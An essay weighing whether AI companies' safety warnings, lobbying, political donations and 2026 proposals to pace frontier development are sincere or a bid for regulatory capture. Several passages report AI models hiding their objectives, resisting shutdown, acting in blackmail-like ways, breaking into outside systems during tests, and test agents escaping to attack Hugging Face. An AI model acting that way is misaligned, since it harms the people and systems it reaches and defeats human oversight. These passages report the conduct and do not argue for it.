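On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust of financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes, so investors have to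 trust the founders more or less indefinitely.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. Headlines focused on Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it acknowledged existed even "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

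Anthropic discloses that its models write a growing share of its code and perform more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan reports that the company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that Anthropic added on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

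According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's own business. This suggests that Anthropic does not expect strict rules to entrench it, but the evidence is only weak. Almost every company that sells shares lists regulation as a risk, and a company can want one law and fear another.

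Anthropic also told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* interprets this as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the danger. But in the quoted words, Anthropic claims only to be different. That could mean that it is careful, and perhaps that it is better for Anthropic to build AI than for others to, but it falls well short of a claim that only Anthropic should.

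The critics have better support in what the founders wrote about money. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the founders present their devotion to the mission as a major competitive advantage that helps them attract talented people, and they list drifting away from the mission as a business risk. So Anthropic says that its reputation for caring about safety is commercially valuable, though that doesn't mean the concern is insincere.

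### Does the prospectus play down the danger?

Most reporters thought the prospectus was remarkably frank, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the AI industry in his newsletter thezvi, disagreed. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, all to sound like a normal company.

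A sentence quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) warns that advanced systems could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", without naming anyone who might be irresponsible. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The State of AI reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. "Could pose" is mild compared with those numbers and with Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a turbulent rite of passage that will "test who we are as a species".

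The word "briefly" is more doubtful. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* noted "repeated mention" of existential risks, although several mentions can still be a tiny part of a novel-length section. The charge that alignment looks prosaic fits many of the warnings, which end with harm to Anthropic's reputation or business. But risk factors exist to tell shareholders how they might lose money, so even existential risks have to be presented as threats to earnings. The details are also far from reassuring. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and that models had resisted shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

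The record on costs is mixed. Anthropic bars its models from mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it told investors that these limits had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). After Anthropic took that position publicly in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Mowshowitz's summary seems too harsh on this point, but these limits concern what governments may do with Claude. They don't show that Anthropic would give up revenue to avoid losing control of a future model, which is the cost Mowshowitz cares about.

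He has a stronger case on slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also says that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Its contracts give it another reason not to slow down alone. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, and some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would be paying for many computers that it wasn't fully using.

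The "better us" argument gives Anthropic a principled reason for the same refusal, since a careful company that slows down alone lets a careless one take the lead. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about motive. It does show that the fourth premise offers little protection, because a company that is only as careful as its rivals allow will be about as careful as they are.

### What each kind of text can show about motive

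Companies write founding documents and essays for readers they hope to impress. These texts are most useful as commitments that outsiders can later hold the companies to, such as the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival.

Private emails are better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not expect the public to read them. Altman's email shows that he cited the danger of AI before he had anything to sell. But the email was also a pitch, and the parties to a lawsuit choose which emails to put forward.

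Securities filings are different because mistakes in them can be expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters if a prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one in a way that makes it misleading. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that talking about existential risk had helped Anthropic set its products apart and had carried unusually few consequences until the company had to include the subject in a document its officers would sign.

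Anthropic did include the extinction warning, so it passed a test that essays don't face, but that test is easier than it looks. Lawyers like to disclose too much, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it happens. Since Amodei and Hubinger had already spoken publicly about extinction, leaving it out would have been the riskier choice. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers took these statements seriously, but much weaker evidence that its executives are deeply worried about extinction.

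The same point weakens Mowshowitz's inference from tone. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June and amended it five times before the public saw it. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that companies often revise such drafts in response to comments from SEC staff, though they also make changes for other reasons. A flat sentence about extinction may therefore reflect what Anthropic believes, what its lawyers would approve, or what a regulator asked for.

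The law also treats factual claims more strictly than vague praise, which courts usually dismiss as salesmanship. Anthropic therefore takes almost no legal risk by calling itself "a deeply values-driven organization". Its statement that refusing certain military and surveillance work cost it revenue is a factual claim that investors could check and sue over. That statement deserves more weight than all 42 uses of "Company Purpose" that the Los Angeles Times counted.

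## What companies asked for when laws were drafted

A company's response to a draft law is better evidence of its intentions than an essay or a prospectus, because the draft specifies obligations and penalties. If the leading developers wanted barriers to entry, they would probably have supported strict bills, especially ones that burden smaller rivals. If they wanted less regulation for themselves, they would probably have opposed those bills or asked for weaker versions.

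### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It put the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and by 2022 legislators were considering whether general-purpose models like GPT-3 should count as high-risk too. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and that the company sent officials a seven-page white paper that September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

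OpenAI asked European legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its output could falsely pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks like drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to make quick safety updates to a model without a long official assessment first. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of foundation models (powerful models trained on large quantities of data) a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

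The documents are a little less damning than the headline. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so it did not take the two positions at the same time. Some of its objections were also reasonable, since an amendment about text that passes for human writing could have covered almost any chatbot. Still, in May 2023, while touring capitals to call for global regulation, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when legislators proposed making them a legal minimum.

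None of this would have kept rivals out. OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the company that built it. This was an attempt to pass responsibility to customers, one of the signs of strategy listed earlier, but it would have made the rules weaker for every developer.

In November 2023 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French startup Mistral AI, compared a foundation model to the programming language C, in a passage that Willison reproduced. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but not the language people use to write it. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

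Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha were decisive, after a long lobbying campaign by the big American companies. It also found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, though that figure can't show what the meetings achieved. Mistral was also less of an outsider than it appeared. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied.

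Mistral had its own good reasons to want light rules, so the partnership doesn't prove that it was lobbying for Microsoft. It got only part of what it wanted. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a measure of total computing used), but it excused open-weight models below that level from some paperwork.

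### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was much closer to what Altman had described to the Senate, though unlike his plan it required no licence. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by models more capable than any then known to exist. It applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

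OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be left to the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, which put Andreessen Horowitz on the same side as the developers it accuses of wanting regulation. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI. xAI was then behind the leaders and might have gained if they slowed down, but Musk had been calling for oversight since before he owned an AI company. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter supporting the bill, several of them against their own employer's position.

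Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies liable when a catastrophe happened rather than enforce safety standards beforehand, and it wanted to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted much of this. He removed the division and the criminal penalty for perjury, limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

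These amendments weakened the duties but did little to change which companies they applied to. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety for a state agency to prescribe the details, which was a fair point in 2024. But liability is an odd remedy for a company worried about extinction to prefer, because lawsuits require survivors. An incumbent that wanted a barrier to entry would also have had no reason to remove the regulator.

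The best argument that SB 1047 would have protected incumbents concerned open-weight models. A developer would have stayed responsible for a modified version of its model unless the person modifying it spent more than $10 million, and Meta can't supervise everyone who downloads Llama. If Meta had stopped releasing its largest models, startups that the bill exempted would still have lost free models to build on. OpenAI kept its best models closed and could have gained from this, but it opposed the bill.

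Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered only the largest models, a limit meant to protect small developers, and he objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used the models.

### Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

Wiener then introduced a more modest bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

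Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have weakened the state law's requirements by letting companies substitute others, including some they negotiated themselves. Meta reportedly lobbied against the bill and then called the signed law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz said the law showed some consideration for startups, but still thought that regulating how companies develop AI would entrench the biggest ones.

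New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

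The amendments to New York's RAISE Act weakened the duties it imposed and also narrowed its coverage. The original act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their models, while the amended one applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The companies that gained from the narrower coverage were new ones, since a laboratory with no sales could have been covered by the original act but is exempt from the amended one.

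Illinois's SB 315 (2026) uses the same $500 million threshold but also requires audits from 2028. It is a harder test of the companies' sincerity than SB 53 because they must pay for an outsider to check their work. As in the earlier $20 million example, the burden will be heaviest for a company that has just passed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states, which it didn't list, and that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

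In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors with rules against conflicts of interest, making it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one. SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of the regulatory markets that Hadfield examines, with state-approved private bodies certifying developers. Its first draft gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries their models caused. Support for a bill containing that defence is weak evidence of concern about safety, since protection from lawsuits may be worth far more to a rich company than certification costs.

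### Federal pre-emption of state laws

As states passed these laws, the companies argued about whether Congress should override (pre-empt) them. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for a federal approach that would displace state rules. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without creating a federal safety standard to replace them. Lobbyists for Google and Meta reportedly supported the moratorium. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a framework under which Congress would override them.

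When Anthropic (2026) announced a large political donation in February, it opposed pre-empting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards of its own. It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, and wrote that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models, which matches the bills it supported.

The few large developers covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the most to gain from overriding them. A startup below the threshold has almost no obligations under either law, and would still have almost none if all fifty states copied them. The usual argument for pre-emption, that a startup can't afford lawyers for fifty different laws, is therefore a poor one against these two. That cost is a serious problem, though, with laws like Colorado's on discrimination by AI systems, which reaches many ordinary businesses.

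The table groups companies by their positions, leaving out those whose position on a measure is unclear.

| Measure | Supported | Sought amendment | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | – | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft (weaker duties for general-purpose models); Mistral (no rules for foundation models as such) | – |
| California SB 1047 | Musk, owner of xAI | Anthropic (weaker enforcement, much the same coverage), then cautious approval | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
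| California SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI (weaker duties, through substitutes) | Meta (reportedly), Andreessen Horowitz |
| New York RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, after amendment | Clark of Anthropic criticised the first version (its breadth, and its fines on smaller companies) | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic, if it is among the state laws the company says it supported | – | – |
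| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI and Anthropic (reportedly) | – | – |
| Federal pre-emption | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic (only with stronger federal duties) | – |

### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). They spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026), and $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.7 million and OpenAI $3.7 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying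 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That is more than Anthropic, which Sacks accused of running a sophisticated capture strategy, spent in all three quarters.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three disclosures that Infobae cites total only $5.79 million, a gap Infobae attributes to the companies' different accounting methods. Across the whole industry, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

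Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic's covered children's online safety, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data centers pay the electricity costs they impose on households. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its best models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help companies warn each other about dangerous behavior in their models, or help them coordinate in ways antitrust law is meant to prevent.

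### Leading the Future and Public First

Donations to political committees are easier to interpret than lobbying budgets, because the committees state their aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network says it wants a single national framework for AI. Its affiliate Build American AI opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's March framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

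Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and says it supports candidates who favour more oversight. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, about a quarter, and gave another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share at half, but seems to compare donations up to July with a total from June.

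Anthropic says neither donation can be used to elect a candidate. This restriction has less effect than it appears to, because money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from election records that Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the June primary, but the race seems to have weakened support for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million in 2026, withdrew a promise of $25 million more. Sledge calculated shortly before the November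 election that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

By the end, Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Several also disagree with the group. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

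Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong, at least about elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Leading the Future may get more for its money, because stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. After the election, the group's spokesman reminded the other side that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

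### Barriers to entry or weaker rules

OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 fits ordinary lobbying for weaker rules. It asked Europe for lighter duties, opposed SB 1047, sought substitutes for SB 53 and asked for federal pre-emption of state laws. The main evidence that it wanted a barrier to entry is Altman's 2023 proposal for licences, but OpenAI opposed a milder measure when California proposed one. It may have wanted a federal licence it could shape rather than a state law it couldn't, which would fit the barrier account. By 2025, however, it was asking Washington for relief from state laws, and its president was funding a committee alongside Andreessen, who had accused companies like OpenAI of wanting too much regulation. OpenAI reportedly supported the two California bills in 2026, which is a real change, but it came after several states had acted and strict rules had become harder to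 avoid.

Incumbents such as Google and Meta also lobbied for lighter rules. So did Mistral, a challenger, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in challengers. If this lobbying left the public with rules that were too weak, it would count as corrosive capture.

Anthropic is the hardest case because it has supported more regulation than its competitors and paid for a campaign to get it. Its record is the only one that could fit the claim that AI companies seek regulation as a barrier to competitors. The $40 million it gave Public First Action is about 0.06% of a year's revenue at $65 billion, too little to count as a costly signal. The most plausible version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs by making its own practices compulsory. A law requiring a published safety framework adds very little cost for Anthropic, which published one in 2023. But OpenAI, Google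 DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too, so SB 53 gives Anthropic only a small advantage over them, and it does not apply to most startups. Anthropic also asked California for weaker enforcement in 2024, although stronger enforcement would have burdened its rivals more.

Thresholds that exempt small firms make it hard to argue that these laws were designed to keep out "the little players", as Marcus put it. They are weaker evidence of what the large companies wanted, since legislators wrote the thresholds and small firms often win exemptions anyway, as Stigler's example of the refiners shows. A threshold can also cover smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and a law that counted only operations would then cover much smaller developers. SB 1047 avoided this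 by also requiring a high training cost, and the later laws mostly avoid it by using revenue thresholds.

The laws passed so far mostly require large developers to publish and report information, which is too little to keep any company out of the market. In July 2026 Anthropic called for a power to block releases, and it included one in a draft bill that October. Like licences, such a power could do much more to hold back newcomers.

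## The 2026 proposals to slow development together

In 2026 the heads of the leading companies also asked for limits on how fast all of them could improve their models. Antitrust law is largely meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the suspicion that this request is self-interested is unusually serious.

### From certification to a speed limit

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei described political institutions as slow and asked for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

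By mid-July, Altman and Hassabis had published plans too. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, but Axios found that each had a different institution in mind. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the start. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that American brokers pay for and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

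Altman's plan could do the most to shut out newcomers, since a company without a certificate might lose its customers and the models it builds on. The risk in Hassabis's plan is that the companies paying for a standards body will expect a say in its standards.

These plans were about testing, but by September the leaders were also discussing how fast to develop AI. In July OpenAI had tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Hundreds of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought the fear of extinction to a much larger audience. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the next day.

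Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he never explained how he reached this forecast. The objection is fair, though the argument for caution doesn't depend on the timeline.

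Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives third-party evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*). Hassabis also endorsed a version of the plan.

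On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But no court can enforce the accord, and none of those measures limits how fast a company develops AI.

Amodei published his next essay on 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported. By then Anthropic had also circulated draft legislation in Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. HotAir, a conservative opinion site that is hostile to him, summarised them in some detail:

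1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
3. Every frontier developer has embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from organisations it has licensed.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
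5. A government agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without the required safeguards.

Amodei called the waiting period a "control rod", after the device that slows a nuclear reactor. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted the law to require.

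### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

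A good motive may not protect an agreement to slow development from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, also cites a 1990 case in which the Court ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees.

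Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the years of litigation before a court ruled. The legal risk of a pause depends on its design, and the least risky designs have other serious weaknesses. The table follows Felstead's analysis.

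| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Lower than for a direct agreement | One company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| The companies make a formal agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se | The commitments and checks that make it work are also evidence against the companies |
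| Congress requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

A promise from the administration not to sue wouldn't remove the antitrust risk. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their damages. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI representatives have told reporters that they discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and other companies. Discussing a pause is different from agreeing to one, but a plaintiff would cite those conversations if the companies then slowed down at the same time.

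Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and in a footnote he mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Reports differ on what such a waiver would cover. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes permission for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes limited protection for developing safety standards together. The first waiver would let companies agree on when customers get a model, and the second on how to test it.

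The idea of an antitrust exemption predates Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, in an effort involving Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. After September, legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

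Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for cooperation on safety but opposes any general exemption for AI companies. One such mechanism would let companies share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, while a public agency decided whether anyone had to stop. The companies would then have little reason to discuss release dates with each other.

### The cartel charge

David Sacks replied to Amodei in September: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He added that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei had suggested, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

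A made-up example shows why a joint slowdown could be profitable even if AI posed no danger. Suppose two companies each earn $30 billion a year, and an upgraded model costs $10 billion. If both upgrade, their customers stay where they are and each company is left with $20 billion. If neither upgrades, each keeps $30 billion. If only one upgrades, it takes $15 billion of sales from the other and ends up with $35 billion, while its rival has $15 billion. Each company will therefore upgrade whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be richer if they agreed not to. Customers would be worse off without the better models.

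People who worry about safety describe the AI race in much the same way. Each company would prefer everyone to slow down, but would fall behind if it did so alone. Because the incentives are so similar, we can infer very little about a company's motive from its enthusiasm for a joint slowdown. Amodei promised that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sacks could read that as an admission of a commercial motive, but anyone trying to persuade competing companies to take part would have to say the same thing.

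The terms of the slowdown are better evidence of its purpose. A cartel wants its restriction to last, while a slowdown for safety should end when developers meet some safety requirement. Amodei's November plan for blocking models fits a safety purpose, because a developer could go ahead once it had the required safeguards. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits less well, since it would apply to safe and dangerous models alike. Amodei argues that the delay would keep people involved in AI development and give them time for more tests.

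The example also overstates Anthropic's savings. Its purchase commitments would oblige it to pay for much of the computing power anyway, though it could use some of the spare computers to serve customers.

The November plan answers part of Sacks's objection differently, because a law that bound every frontier developer wouldn't require an antitrust waiver. But Sacks would treat the companies' insistence on their own regulatory framework as "just another bid for regulatory capture". President Trump's complaint in September was nearly the opposite. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). If the rules would have that effect, Sacks is wrong that the companies would profit from them.

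Il Foglio argues that, even without a secret agreement, a limit a company puts on itself becomes an advantage once the state forces competitors to accept it too. Amodei did ask for this. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", partly because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. But OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily, so a law would add little to its costs. Google and Meta would also have to pay for evaluators, and both can afford them more easily than Anthropic can.

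Il Foglio also points out that companies reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, and concludes that they can't have been paying for fewer rules. But the lobbying over SB 1047 and federal pre-emption suggests that many AI companies were paying for fewer rules.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a more moderate version of the charge. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that governments shouldn't let the companies form "a safety cartel". He would prefer public rules like the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and rules that make it easier for customers to switch supplier. The best reply is that the November plan gives a government agency the power to set thresholds,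 but this only partly answers him, since he also worries that large technology companies can turn their economic power into political influence.

### Fixed costs and missing liability

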